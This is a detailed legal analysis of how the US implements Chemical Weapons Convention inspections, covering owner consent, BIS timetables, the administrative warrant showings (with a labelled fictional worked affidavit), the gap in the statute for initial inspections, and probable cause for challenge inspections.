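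Suppose the OPCW's notice about a Schedule 2 plant arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday, with the inspectors due at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The plant hears by 3 p.m. and has until 7 p.m. to reply. If it refuses at 7 p.m., BIS has 38 hours to get a warrant, including only one full working day. If the notice arrived on Friday morning instead, the inspectors would be due on Sunday and BIS would need to find a judge over the weekend. For a Schedule 3 plant, the Monday notice would leave BIS 110 hours, including four full working days.

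Routine Schedule 1 inspections have the tightest timetable. BIS might have only 14 hours before the team lands, and at most another 12 between when the inspectors present their mandate and when they reach the site. But there are few of these sites, and their owners have usually dealt with inspectors before.

BIS can often beat these figures. It sends its message as soon as the National Authority notifies it, which may be well within the six hours, and its lawyers can draft the application while waiting for the company's reply. But the six-hour target also allows for delay, so 38 hours is a reasonable planning figure, not a guarantee.

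### Who may consent, and to what

Notice must go to both the owner and the operator of the site, but either may consent. Anyone who consents represents that he or she has authority to decide for the facility. In *United States v. Alfred M. Lewis, Inc.* (1970), the Ninth Circuit accepted the consent of a warehouse manager who allowed an inspection after seeing a food inspector's credentials and written notice, and noted that he had his employer's authority to do so. The statute does not address what happens if the owner refuses and the operator agrees. Since each may withhold consent, BIS would be prudent to get a warrant in that case.

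Consent covers any area of the facility, any item in it, interviews with staff, and any records the inspectors need. BIS defines this as the same access that section 305 of the Act, the section on warrants, provides for, so an owner does not get a narrower inspection by consenting. Part 716 has no procedure for partial consent. If a company offered to open its production unit but not the laboratory next door, BIS would probably treat the offer as a refusal and ask a judge for access to both.

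The company has some influence over what counts as the facility, because it draws the boundaries when it files its declaration, before any notice arrives. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, a plant site usually ends at the fence or property line, but where separate businesses share a chemical complex, the boundary can follow the area that one operator controls. The bureau advises such companies to give the declared area its own name, so that inspectors know before they arrive that it's smaller than the complex.

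Within the site, inspectors concentrate on the declared plant and may look at other areas to clear up an ambiguity. During the rulemaking, a company asked BIS for a list of the areas inspectors could see. BIS replied that it couldn't provide one because each inspection is different.

Records often matter as much as buildings. The site must produce the documents behind its declarations, going back at least to the start of the previous calendar year, along with records of how the chemicals moved in, around and out of the plant. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors ask for a material balance covering the three previous years and the current year to date. For production, BIS suggests this equation:

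opening inventory + amount produced = transfers + closing inventory

A plant that starts the year with 5 tons of a chemical, makes 40 and ships 38 should have 7 left. If inspectors find only 4, the company has to account for the other 3, perhaps as waste or as residue in drums. Schedule 3 plants and makers of unscheduled chemicals only have to show enough records for spot checks. The documents stay on site unless the company agrees otherwise.

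Inspectors may also ask for samples, but the person in charge of the site decides who takes them, and no sample may leave the United States for analysis.

### Data outside the inspection

Unless the convention requires access, the Act bars inspectors from examining several kinds of information, even with the owner's consent: data on finances, pricing, personnel, research and patents; sales and marketing data other than shipment records; and data that a company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules. Shipment records are excepted because the material balance cannot be calculated without them. Inspectors also may not search people and vehicles entering the site, or people and private cars leaving it.

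The words "unless required by the Convention" considerably weaken the list of exclusions. For instance, inspectors at a Schedule 1 facility must verify that the quantities made are consistent with the declared purpose. If that purpose is medical research, they may be unable to judge the quantities without seeing some research data. The exclusions are more useful to an ordinary chemical plant, where inspectors have no obvious need for prices or staff files.

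A company can show more than the Act requires. For example, BIS suggests using safety data sheets to confirm what a plant makes, even though companies keep many of those sheets to comply with workplace safety rules.

A separate limit applies to defense technology that the State Department controls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). This includes technical data on Schedule 1 chemicals and some Schedule 2 chemicals, so it can come up at the sites that inspectors most want to understand. Nobody may reveal such technology to the inspectors without US government authorization, and the site must point out any that it knows it has to the host team. The owner's consent waives only its own privacy, not the government's interest in keeping military technology from foreigners. One company wanted BIS to add to the rule that the inspectors' nationalities make no difference, but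 BIS declined because the change would have altered how the State Department's rules work.

### What the host team leader decides

During an inspection, the inspectors direct their requests to the host team leader, the senior federal official on site. The leader decides whether a request to see an area, item or record is reasonable, based on the convention's requirements.

Companies have sought a formal role in these decisions. In 1999 one asked to have its own representatives on the host team. The Bureau of Export Administration replied that the representatives would in effect be members, but that only federal employees could perform duties such as obtaining warrants and representing the United States. Another company wanted the site itself to decide which equipment to cover or remove. The bureau gave that decision to the host team, reasoning that the convention grants the right to take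 protective measures to governments, not companies.

In 2006 a company asked for a rule that the leader must consult the site before deciding whether a request is reasonable. The Bureau of Industry and Security refused, saying that it already consulted sites as a courtesy. That answer was somewhat too sweeping, because the Bureau's own regulations require the leader to consult the site before agreeing to extend an inspection or to let inspectors view other parts of the site. The company has no veto, even when the rules require consultation.

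A company that disagrees strongly with the leader can withdraw its consent, but the law protects withdrawal less clearly than an initial refusal. In 1999, three companies asked the bureau to confirm that neither step was a violation. The bureau agreed about refusal, but said only that withdrawing consent would not be a violation "in most circumstances". It also declined to set a procedure for withdrawal, because much would depend on the timing and on whether the inspectors chose to wait for a warrant or end the inspection. The qualification presumably lets the government act against an owner who withdraws consent to obstruct an inspection, but it also leaves an honest owner unsure when withdrawal would be a violation.

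### Why a facility agreement is not consent

A facility agreement between the US government and the OPCW can settle many of these details beforehand. Every Schedule 1 facility must have one. A Schedule 2 site gets one unless the person in charge and the Technical Secretariat agree that it's unnecessary, and other sites get one only if the person in charge asks for it.

Few owners of Schedule 3 sites had much reason to ask for an agreement, at least at first. As of December 1999, no inspected country had sought one for such a site, and the OPCW had suggested that a request would add two days to the first inspection. The convention also limits inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled-chemical sites in the United States to a combined 20 a year, so the bureau thought inspectors were unlikely to return to a Schedule 3 plant within five to ten years.

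An owner may help BIS prepare for the negotiations on a facility agreement, observe them where practicable, and comment on the final draft. The owner cannot block the agreement, because the convention gives that power only to the two parties, so it would be unfair to treat the agreement as the owner's consent. Part 716 avoids this by providing that a facility agreement does not in any way limit the owner's right to refuse consent. If the owner does consent, the inspection follows the agreement.

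### Whether consent under these conditions is voluntary

An owner could argue that its consent was not voluntary, since it had four hours to decide and knew that the government would go to a judge if it refused. The argument would matter most if the government later tried to use what it found as evidence against the company. In *Bumper v. North Carolina*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the prosecution must prove consent was voluntary and cannot do so by showing "no more than acquiescence to a claim of lawful authority". The Court applied this rule even though Hattie Leath, who allowed the search after an officer told her of a warrant, testified that she did so of her own free will.

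BIS tells owners only that it will seek a warrant if they refuse, not that it will get one. Courts treat this difference as important. North Carolina Criminal Law, a blog from the University of North Carolina, describes a 2022 state case in which an officer told a woman that he felt he had probable cause to apply for a warrant. The court upheld her consent because the officer had given an opinion, not an ultimatum. Three federal appeals courts have also held that mentioning a warrant application does not necessarily invalidate consent. The blog warns that a flat statement such as "I will get a warrant" is riskier because it suggests that refusing is pointless.

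A judge has little room to refuse BIS an administrative warrant, so an official who told a plant manager that the warrant was a formality would be more or less right. But saying so would make the manager's consent easier to challenge.

A threat to seek a warrant is more likely to make consent involuntary when the government has no grounds for one. In a Nevada case that the blog cites, officers who had only an anonymous tip said they would seek a warrant, and the court found the resulting consent involuntary. BIS will rarely lack grounds for a warrant when the OPCW has properly chosen a declared plant, but it would lack them for a third routine inspection of a Schedule 2 site in one year, because the Act allows only two.

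The four-hour limit seems a smaller problem. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte*, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to look for subtly coercive questions and for any vulnerability in the person who consents. The passenger in that case answered immediately, at the roadside, at about 2:40 a.m. A chemical company has a written request and enough time to call a lawyer. If it doesn't respond, it loses only the chance to avoid a warrant application.

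Courts have also been fairly quick to find consent in business inspections. In *Lake Butler Apparel Co. v. Secretary of Labor* (1975), the Fifth Circuit applied *Schneckloth* to a routine workplace safety visit and found it "purely consensual" because the company's president had walked through the plant with the inspector. California Workplace Law Blog's *Employers Consent to Cal/OSHA Inspection Deemed Voluntary* (2020) describes a more intimidating visit, in which officials from another agency came with handguns and bulletproof vests. The owner's son testified that he did not believe he could refuse, but a state appeals court upheld the consent because the safety inspector had asked permission and intimidation alone did not invalidate it. On that reasoning, the FBI agent who accompanies an OPCW team would not invalidate consent either, particularly as the company normally gives it before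 the agent arrives.

The courts' confidence rests partly on the assumption that businesses know the routine. In *United States v. Thriftimart* (1970), quoted by the FDA Law Blog, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that someone facing a food inspection is "not likely to be uninformed or surprised" because such inspections happen regularly. That holds for a Schedule 1 facility, but much less for a Schedule 3 plant that might be inspected once in a decade. Its manager may not know that the Act allows refusal, and part 716 does not require BIS's message to mention it. *Schneckloth* does not require such a warning, partly because the Court thought warnings impractical in the informal settings where police usually ask for consent. That reason hardly applies to a written request from a federal agency. BIS could remove much of the remaining doubt by adding one sentence about the right to refuse.

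## The administrative warrant for routine chemical inspections

When the owner of a declared plant refuses a routine inspection, or lets the four hours pass without answering, BIS must ask a federal judge for an administrative warrant. Section 305 of the 1998 Act (22 U.S.C. § 6725) sets the rules for the application. The government must give the judge the information the OPCW supplied about why it chose the site, and any other information the government has on whether the choice was reasonable. It must also submit an affidavit showing eight things, lettered (A) to (H). Once it does, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant.

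The eight showings deal with whether the convention allows the particular inspection and what its scope may be, not with whether the plant has broken a rule.

### What the affidavit must show

Officials can show (A), that the convention is in force for the United States, in one sentence. This requirement would matter only if the country withdrew. The Act would then remain law, but officials could no longer use it to get a warrant to inspect a private plant.

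For showing (B), the government must establish that the site has to report data under the Act and is also subject to routine inspection under the convention. It must establish both because some plants have to report but are not open to routine inspection. A Schedule 3 plant, for example, must report once it makes more than 30 metric tons of a chemical in a year, but inspectors may visit only if production exceeds 200 metric tons. The requirement also prevents the government from using this easily obtained warrant to enter a warehouse that appears in no declaration.

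Two exemptions that the U.S. Senate approved in 1997 limit (B) further. The first exempts a mixture from reporting and routine inspection if it contains less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. The percentage is measured by volume or by weight, whichever is lower, which favors the owner in borderline cases. The other covers unscheduled organic chemicals that form by accident and leave a plant in its waste. Its drafters had in mind paper manufacturers, who feared the cost of monitoring their waste streams. Senator Biden thought it too broad, because checking waste is one of the least intrusive ways to find out whether a plant deserves a closer look.

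Showing (C) is the purpose of the inspection, which depends on the chemicals:

- At a privately owned Schedule 1 facility, inspectors check that the plant makes no Schedule 1 agents except those it has declared, that its declared quantities are correct and fit the declared need, and that nobody has diverted any.
- At a Schedule 2 facility, they check that the plant's activities comply with the convention and match its declaration.
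- At Schedule 3 and other chemical plants, they check only that activities match the declaration.

Tying the warrant to one of these purposes makes it harder to use a treaty inspection as a pretext for investigating something else, such as pollution or unpaid taxes. The regulations differ slightly from the Act on Schedule 3 plants. Part 716 gives inspectors there the aim of verifying that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present, which the Act does not mention. A plant that secretly made sarin would also have filed a false declaration, so a judge would probably treat checking for Schedule 1 chemicals as part of verifying the declaration. BIS would still be wise to explain the connection in the affidavit.

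Showing (D) lists "the items, documents, and areas to be searched and seized". The Supreme Court stressed in *Barlow's* that owners need to know what an inspector may examine, and they learn this from the list. This showing also gives the government the most freedom, because the Act does not limit the list's length.

Showing (E) covers the annual caps, which protect companies from repeated visits. A Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or unscheduled-chemical site must have had no more than one routine inspection already that calendar year, so the maximum is two. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled-chemical sites, the new inspection also must not bring "the number of routine inspections in the United States" above 20.

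Read literally, that second cap covers every routine inspection in the country, including those at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites. Under Part 716, only visits to Schedule 3 and unscheduled-chemical sites count. Suppose inspectors have made nine routine visits to Schedule 1 and 2 sites this year and eleven to the others. The next Schedule 3 inspection would be the 21st on the literal reading, which exceeds the cap, but only the 12th on BIS's. A judge would probably side with BIS, because BIS describes its count as the convention's own and the Act exists to carry out the convention, though the owner's argument isn't frivolous.

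Showing (F) concerns how the OPCW selected the site. Showing (G) gives the earliest start and latest finish of the inspection, so that officials cannot hold a warrant and use it months later. Showing (H) is that the inspection will not exceed the convention's time limit unless the owner, operator or agent in charge agrees. Showing (H) offers little protection at a Schedule 1 facility, where the convention sets no fixed maximum, so the dates in (G) are the firmer protection there.

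### Selection as neutral criteria

The chemical statute turns the neutral criteria of *Barlow's* into a separate test for each type of site, and some tests are much stricter than others.

For Schedule 3 and unscheduled-chemical sites, the OPCW must have chosen the site at random, using a method such as specially designed software. The selection is weighted by two factors, an equitable geographical spread of inspections and the information the Technical Secretariat has about the chemical, the site and the work done there. A plant with twice the weight of another has twice the chance of being inspected.

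This is stricter than *Barlow's* required, since no official picks the plant. But someone sets the weights, and a suspicion about one company could in principle affect the "information" factor. The Act does not require the affidavit to disclose the weights. OSHA's vague application fell short in *Barlow's*, and an affidavit that merely called the selection "random" would invite the same objection. BIS can avoid that objection by describing the selection method and attaching whatever explanation the OPCW sent.

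The test for Schedule 2 sites is softer. The Technical Secretariat must have given "due consideration" to the risk posed by the chemical, the characteristics of the site and the activities there, taking into account any facility agreement and the results of earlier inspections. It would be hard to prove that an organization had failed to consider something. What helps is that inspectors collect the information under fixed headings on their first visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists these in part 716:

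- the toxicity of the chemicals and of the products made with them,
- the quantity of scheduled chemicals usually in storage,
- the quantity of feedstock for them usually in storage,
- the plant's production capacity, and
- how easily the site could start making, storing or loading toxic chemicals.

The OPCW uses this assessment to decide how often to reinspect a site, and the facility agreement, if there is one, states the frequency. If the owner later refuses an inspection, the government can usually show the judge a plan that predates the dispute. Such a plan is close to what the Court approved in 1978, when it gave the desired frequency of inspections as an example of a neutral criterion. The government's case is weaker for a site without a facility agreement, because the judge has little evidence except the OPCW's account of its own reasoning.

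The OPCW does not select among Schedule 1 facilities, because every declared facility is open to inspection. The affidavit must instead show that the intensity, length, timing and manner of the visit reflect the risk, given the quantities produced, the type of facility and the work it does. There is no numerical cap, but the year's inspections must not exceed the number "reasonably required" by that risk. A laboratory that made 150 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for medical research and faced its fifth inspection in a year would have a fair argument that five was too many.

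All three tests share a practical weakness. The US official who signs the affidavit was not in The Hague when the OPCW made its selection. Warrant applications often rely on secondhand information, so this does not defeat the application, but the judge has no practical way to question the people who made the selection. OSHA, by contrast, could have sent to court the officials who put Barlow's business on the list.

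### What is left for the judge

A critic could conclude that the judge has no real role, because the judge must promptly issue the warrant once the government swears to the showings listed in the statute. The Act at least requires a judge or magistrate judge of a federal district court to handle the application, whereas the U.S. Senate bill of April 1997 would have allowed "any official authorized to issue search warrants" to do so.

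On the better reading, the judge has a limited but meaningful role in reviewing the application. The affidavit must show the eight points, and merely asserting them may not be enough. If the affidavit omits the number of earlier visits, or if the attached declaration puts production below the inspection threshold, the judge can refuse the warrant or ask for more information. The separate duty to supply information on the reasonableness of the selection also makes sense only if the judge may use that information. The judge can therefore decide whether the OPCW followed its own rules in choosing the plant, but cannot demand evidence of a violation, ask whether another plant would have been a better choice, or reject the application because the company has valuable secrets.

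That is roughly the division of labor the Supreme Court described in *Camara*, where the judge checks the inspector's authority but does not review the inspection policy. It also partly answers Justice Clark's concern about preprinted warrants, because a form for this warrant would leave many details to be filled in.

The hearing is ex parte unless the government asks for something else. The original bill had the same rule. In *Barlow's* the advantage of an ex parte warrant was surprise, but here the owner has known about the inspection for hours and has already refused it, so the justification has to be speed. An owner with a right to appear would want time to prepare, and at a Schedule 2 site two days of preparation would take up the whole period before the inspectors arrive.

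Because the owner is not in the courtroom, a mistake of fact is likely to go unnoticed. Suppose BIS has overlooked an amended declaration that takes a plant below the threshold. The company would spot the error at once, but the judge might never learn of it. The Act lets owners refuse an inspection without giving a reason, but an owner with a factual objection can reduce this risk by sending it to BIS along with the refusal. The government would then find it hard to justify withholding from the judge information that bears on whether the selection was reasonable. The government can also request a hearing with both sides present, and might be willing to do so for a Schedule 3 site, where it has several days.

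### How a warrant can narrow the inspection

The warrant must state everything the affidavit had to show. It must also name the OPCW inspectors, any observers and the accompanying US officials, if their names are known. The owner therefore learns who may enter, why, between which dates, and what they may inspect.

The U.S. Code allows an inspection under the Act to extend to everything on the premises that bears on compliance, including records, processes, controls, structures and vehicles, subject to the terms of any warrant. If the owner consents, the inspectors may inspect any area or item, provided the host team leader finds the request reasonable. Under a warrant, they may inspect only what is on the list in (D), and they need the owner's permission or another warrant to enter an unlisted building.

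A less obvious difference is that consent under part 716 includes interviews with staff, whereas a warrant under (D) covers only items, documents and areas. Inspectors with a warrant can enter the control room, but nothing in (D) obliges the operator on duty to answer their questions. Congress also left out the subpoena power in the administration's bill, which would have let agencies compel testimony. This could matter quite a lot in practice, because a company's records may show a gap of three tons that an employee could quickly explain.

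Refusing consent also seems to give an owner a veto over extending the inspection, which a cooperative owner lacks. Under part 716, the host team leader can agree with the inspectors to extend an inspection after consulting the site. For an inspection under a warrant, (H) allows time beyond the convention's limit only if the owner, operator or agent in charge agrees. The government could reply that an extension agreed with the inspectors is itself within the convention's limits, but then the clause about the owner's agreement would have almost no effect.

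Refusing consent does not guarantee a narrower inspection. The government drafts the list and has a strong incentive to draft it broadly, since BIS equates consent with the access available under section 305. How much a refusal narrows the inspection depends on how carefully the judge reads (D).

### A worked affidavit

The company, people and events in this example are invented. Tillbrook Chemical makes triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, at a plant in Ohio. It has declared that it produced 4,600 metric tons in 2026. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 3, 2027, the OPCW notifies the State Department that a team will reach the plant at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 8, giving the 120 hours' notice the rules require. BIS's message reaches the plant manager at 1 p.m. She refuses at 5 p.m. and gives no reason. BIS then has 112 hours to get a warrant, including all of Thursday and Friday.

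| Showing | What BIS swears | Support |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Treaty | The convention has been in force for the United States since April 29, 1997 | Public record |
| (B) Site | Tillbrook made more than 30 tons of a Schedule 3 chemical in 2026, so it must report, and more than 200 tons, so it is subject to routine inspection | Tillbrook's declaration: 4,600 tons, at 99 percent concentration |
| (C) Purpose | To verify that the plant's activities are consistent with its declaration | The Act's wording for Schedule 3 |
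| (D) Search | Triethanolamine reactors, distillation unit, storage tanks, loading area, control room, plant laboratory and waste treatment; samples from these areas; production, inventory and shipment records since January 1, 2026 | Site plan and part 716 |
| (E) Caps | Tillbrook has had no routine inspection in 2027. This would be the fourth at a US Schedule 3 or unscheduled-chemical site this year, and the seventh routine inspection of any kind | BIS's inspection log |
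| (F) Selection | The Technical Secretariat drew the site at random by computer, using the two weighting factors in the Act | OPCW notification and a description of the method |
| (G) Dates | Start no earlier than 9 a.m. on March 8; finish no later than 5 p.m. on March 10 | OPCW notification |
| (H) Duration | No more than 24 hours, not counting the opening briefing and the meeting on preliminary findings | The convention's limit for Schedule 3 |

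BIS could copy (A), (C) and (H) from its last Schedule 3 application. The facts in (B) and (E) are specific to Tillbrook, but the judge can check them in a few minutes. Giving both counts in (E) lets BIS avoid the argument over which inspections fall under the national cap.

A careful judge would spend most of her time on (D) and (F). She might ask why inspectors need the laboratory, and BIS could answer that inspectors can see from its test logs what the plant has actually been making. If the building also houses a research group working on new products, she might limit the warrant to the quality-control benches, because the Act generally keeps research data out of inspections. On (F), she might ask how BIS knows that the draw was random. BIS can only say that the OPCW reported a random draw and that the convention requires one. That is probably enough unless there is some sign that the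 OPCW singled out Tillbrook.

Small changes in the facts would defeat the application. If Tillbrook had made 190 tons in 2026 and expected to make 180 in the next year, showing (B) would fail. If inspectors had already made two routine visits in 2027, showing (E) would fail. Arguing that the plant looked suspicious would not help BIS in either case, because suspicion is not one of the eight showings.

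Suppose the judge signs the warrant on Friday, and on Monday afternoon the inspectors notice new pipework running to a shed that is not on the list. If Tillbrook had consented to the inspection, the host team leader could have let them look inside after consulting the manager. Under the warrant, the manager can keep the shed closed, and BIS has less than a day to go back to the judge. BIS could have asked on Thursday for access to any part of the declared site where inspectors needed to clear up an ambiguity. Part 716 describes inspections in much those terms, so the judge might have agreed. But such a clause would weaken the list in (D), because the limits of the search would be decided during the inspection.

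### The missing rule for initial inspections

The eight showings apply only to a "routine inspection", which the U.S. Code defines as an inspection under Article VI of the convention "other than an 'initial inspection'". Another part of section 6725 covers challenge inspections. The section sets no standard for a warrant when an owner refuses a plant's initial inspection. However, BIS says in part 716 that it will seek administrative warrants "as provided by the Act" for both initial and routine inspections.

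The gap affects only Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites, because part 716 treats every inspection of a Schedule 3 or unscheduled-chemical site as routine. Tillbrook's lawyers could not have used the gap. A new Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold is due an initial inspection within a year of its declaration. Under the 2006 rules of BIS (formerly the Bureau of Export Administration), a new Schedule 1 facility must file a declaration at least 200 days before it starts making more than 100 grams a year. Its initial inspection is due within 200 days of filing. The gap presumably affected the most plants when US inspections began, because those already in operation had not yet had an initial inspection.

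The legislative history does not explain the exclusion. The administration's bill had one warrant procedure for "any inspection", so initial inspections needed no separate rule. The Judiciary Committee's substitute created the problem by dividing inspections into routine and challenge and defining routine inspections too narrowly. None of the senators who spoke when the U.S. Senate passed the substitute gave a reason. Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the committee, said the warrant requirement "must be satisfied for all inspections", which suggests that he saw no gap. Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* summarizes the Senate's earlier ratification condition as providing for an administrative warrant for "any routine inspection of a declared facility", with no exception for initial inspections.

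The Bureau of Export Administration noticed the Act's definition of "routine". In the introduction to its 1999 rules, it described inspections of declared facilities as "initial and subsequent ('routine,' under the Act)". In the next paragraph, on refusals, it said that Commerce intended to seek an administrative warrant under section 305, but did not address whether section 305 covers initial inspections.

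The drafters may have written the exclusion in (E) with the annual caps in mind. If an initial inspection is not routine, it does not count toward the two routine visits a site may receive in a year. That would be a sensible reason, but the definition applies throughout, so the exclusion also removed initial inspections from the warrant rules and from the six-hour target for notifying owners. BIS extended the six-hour target to initial inspections by regulation, which it could do because the rule binds only the government, but it cannot give a judge the power to issue a warrant by regulation.

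The gap is hard to read as requiring the owner's consent before the government may inspect a new Schedule 2 plant. Under that reading, a single refusal could put the United States in breach of the convention, and it would block the inspection at which the OPCW collects information for its later decisions about risk. An owner who wanted to exploit the gap would argue that Congress provided warrants for two kinds of inspection and left out a third, so the third requires consent.

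The government's best answer is in section 6725(a), which applies to every inspection under the convention. It directs the government to ask for consent, lets the owner refuse, and then allows the government to "seek a search warrant from a United States magistrate judge". On this reading, the Act authorizes a warrant for an initial inspection but leaves the standard for issuing it to the Fourth Amendment, as interpreted in *Barlow's*. Judges already issue warrants to OSHA with little statutory guidance. The workplace safety act contains no warrant procedure because its drafters assumed that inspectors would not need warrants.

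The government should meet that constitutional standard easily, because every new Schedule 2 site above the threshold and every new Schedule 1 facility gets an initial inspection. Inspecting all of them prevents officials from singling out an owner and is arguably more neutral than a weighted lottery. BIS would still be prudent to submit all eight showings, adapting (F) to explain that no selection took place.

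The owner of a new Schedule 1 facility also has a practical reason to consent to the initial inspection. The government must conclude a facility agreement with the OPCW before the plant may begin producing more than 100 grams a year, and the two sides normally draft the agreement during that inspection. Refusing the inspection could therefore delay production.

Congress could close the gap by inserting "initial or" before "routine inspection" in the sentence that requires an administrative warrant and adjusting (F), which for Schedule 2 sites is written as if an earlier inspection has taken place. Congress amended neighboring sections in 2000 and 2001 to deal with FBI agents at weapons destruction plants and contractors at government facilities, but did not change the definition.

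## Challenge inspections and the criminal warrant

In a routine inspection, the government can get a warrant by showing how the OPCW picked the plant. In a challenge inspection, another member country, rather than the OPCW, names the site and explains why it suspects a violation. The site may be a chemical plant, but it could also be a rented warehouse or a private house whose owner has never declared anything. The US government may learn the location only 12 hours before the inspectors land. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires evidence of a crime.

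### How one country accuses another

Article IX of the convention gives any member the right to request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" under another member's jurisdiction, but only to resolve questions about a possible violation. The article's text is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*.

Members are supposed to try to settle doubts by consultation first, and a country has ten days to answer a request for clarification. In the United States, BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, part 717 of its regulations, gives a company five working days to supply information for the reply. Nobody enters the site at this stage, so BIS needs no warrant. But a government that doesn't trust the answers, or doesn't want to alert the suspect, can go straight to a challenge inspection.

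A country that wants a challenge inspection sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, a governing body of 41 member countries. The request must give the size and type of the site, the nature and circumstances of the suspected violation, and "all appropriate information on the basis of which the concern has arisen". The Director-General checks that the request contains these items, but Article IX does not require the Director-General to judge whether the accusation is credible.

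The Council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. It must do so within 12 hours, by a vote of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. Neither the accusing country nor the accused country may take part. Since the inspection otherwise goes ahead, a merely doubtful accusation will probably get through. The Council can decide afterward that a country abused its right to request an inspection, and consider making it pay some of the costs. That may discourage a few bad requests but does little for an owner after inspectors have searched the building.

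### From the airport to the building

Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out, fixes the timetable. Suppose the OPCW notifies the US government at 8 a.m. on a Monday and the team lands 12 hours later, at 8 p.m. The United States then faces these deadlines:

| Latest time for | Undeclared warehouse | Declared Schedule 2 plant |
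|---|---|---|
| US officials to start recording vehicles that leave | 8 a.m. Tuesday | 8 a.m. Tuesday |
| The team to reach the perimeter | 8 a.m. Wednesday | 8 p.m. Tuesday |
| The team to get inside | 8 a.m. Saturday | 11 p.m. Tuesday |

The difference comes from the perimeter. The accusing country draws a line around the area it wants inspected. The line must be at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through a security fence. At an undeclared site, the United States may object and propose a wider line that encloses the first one. The two sides can negotiate for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site. Adding the 36 hours allowed for getting there, the United States must provide access within 108 hours of the team's landing.

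At a declared plant the boundary normally already exists, and the opening briefing may last no more than three hours. The government would therefore have only 39 hours from the OPCW's notice to get a warrant for the declared plant, compared with 120 for the warehouse. (Plants that declare only unscheduled chemicals get the longer timetable.)

While they wait outside, the inspectors may photograph and log the traffic leaving the site and inspect departing trucks, though not employees or their private cars. They may also take air, soil and effluent samples in a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. At the warehouse, they could begin this work three days before anyone has to let them in.

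### Asking a suspect for consent

The government must ask for consent before a challenge inspection too. The BIS rules apply to private sites whether or not they have to file declarations, and the owner again has four hours to answer. But the six-hour target for notifying the owner does not apply, and the State Department, as National Authority, may send the notice at "any appropriate time" after hearing from the OPCW. Officials may need some of that time to find out who owns or occupies the building.

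Under the U.S. Code, the notice must include "all appropriate evidence or reasons" that the accusing country has given. This is strange for a criminal search, because police don't normally tell a suspect that they are about to apply for a warrant, show him some of the evidence and give him four hours to consider it. The notice helps an innocent owner a good deal, since he can explain the suspicious delivery or the smell that the neighbors reported, but it also gives a guilty owner time to start removing evidence.

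Officials can reduce the risk somewhat by delaying the notice until someone is watching the exits and by withholding evidence that would expose a source, which the word "appropriate" probably allows. But the Act still requires them to request consent before any inspection.

If the owner consents, the inspection follows the convention's rules. It may last up to 84 hours, unless the inspectors and the host team leader agree to extend it. An innocent owner has a strong reason to consent, since the OPCW will send the inspectors' report to every member country.

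### What Justice has to show

If the owner refuses or lets the four hours pass, BIS helps the Justice Department apply for a criminal warrant. In routine cases, BIS seeks a warrant itself. The difference makes sense because federal prosecutors, unlike BIS officials, regularly apply for criminal warrants.

The rule is in section 6725(b)(4), under the heading "Routine inspections", which looks like another drafting error that Congress never fixed. The text covers "any challenge inspection", and courts don't usually let a heading override plain words, though a lawyer for the owner might still try to argue from the heading.

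The Justice Department must give the judge the OPCW's information about why the accusing country chose the site, along with that country's evidence or reasons. It must describe the planned inspection, including its length, the areas and records inspectors want to see, the samples they want to take, and the members of the team. It must also supply any other evidence that gives probable cause to believe that someone has committed or is committing "a violation of this chapter".

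This last requirement lets the US government supplement a thin foreign accusation with whatever its own agencies know. It also makes clear that the judge is looking for a violation of American law, so another country's concern under the treaty isn't enough. The text Congress passed has "this Act" where the code has "this chapter", so it covers the Act's criminal ban on chemical weapons even though that ban is now in a different part of the code.

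For a routine inspection, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant once the affidavit covers the eight showings. Congress left those words out for challenge inspections, where the judge has to weigh the evidence and can find it insufficient.

The warrant must state the type and purpose of the inspection, the areas open to it, and its earliest start and latest finish. It must list the samples that inspectors may take and the "items, documents, data, equipment, and computers" that they may inspect or seize. It must also name the inspectors and the accompanying federal employees. A warrant for a routine inspection has to name them only if the government knows who they are.

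The Act also seems to mention observers in the wrong list. Under Article IX of the Convention, the accusing country may send an observer to a challenge inspection if the inspected country agrees. Yet the Act includes observers in its list for routine warrants but not in its list for challenge inspections. An owner could argue that a criminal warrant admits the inspectors but not the observer, who, unlike them, can be a national of the accusing country. The Justice Department would be wise to name the observer in its application. If the judge removed the name, the United States could refuse the observer, and the OPCW's final report would record the refusal.

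### Whether an accusation amounts to probable cause

The criminal standard came from the treaty's critics. Just before the Senate vote, the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) credited it to compromise language from Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms, which the Senate then adopted as part of Condition 28. The foundation opposed the treaty and still feared that companies with federal contracts would lose the right to object. The 1998 Act later addressed this concern by banning forced waivers.

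In *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, the lawyers Hersey and Ventura (1998) made the fullest argument that the standard would defeat challenge inspections. They were writing about S. 610 as Lugar introduced it on April 17, 1997, which required the four-point sworn statement but not probable cause. They argued that the Fourth Amendment requires probable cause whatever the bill said, and that the government would seldom have it. Congress later wrote probable cause into the Act, which answered their objection to the bill but made their prediction more important, because a judge who finds too little evidence now has no statutory basis for issuing the warrant.

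The argument starts from *Illinois v. Gates*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision on tips from informants. A judge must ask whether, given all the circumstances, there is a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place. The informant's truthfulness and the source of the informant's knowledge both bear on this. In a challenge inspection, the informant is in effect a foreign government, which may well have got its information from a spy and has no duty to say so. The accusation then passes through the OPCW and the State Department to the Justice Department, and nobody along the way can vouch for it.

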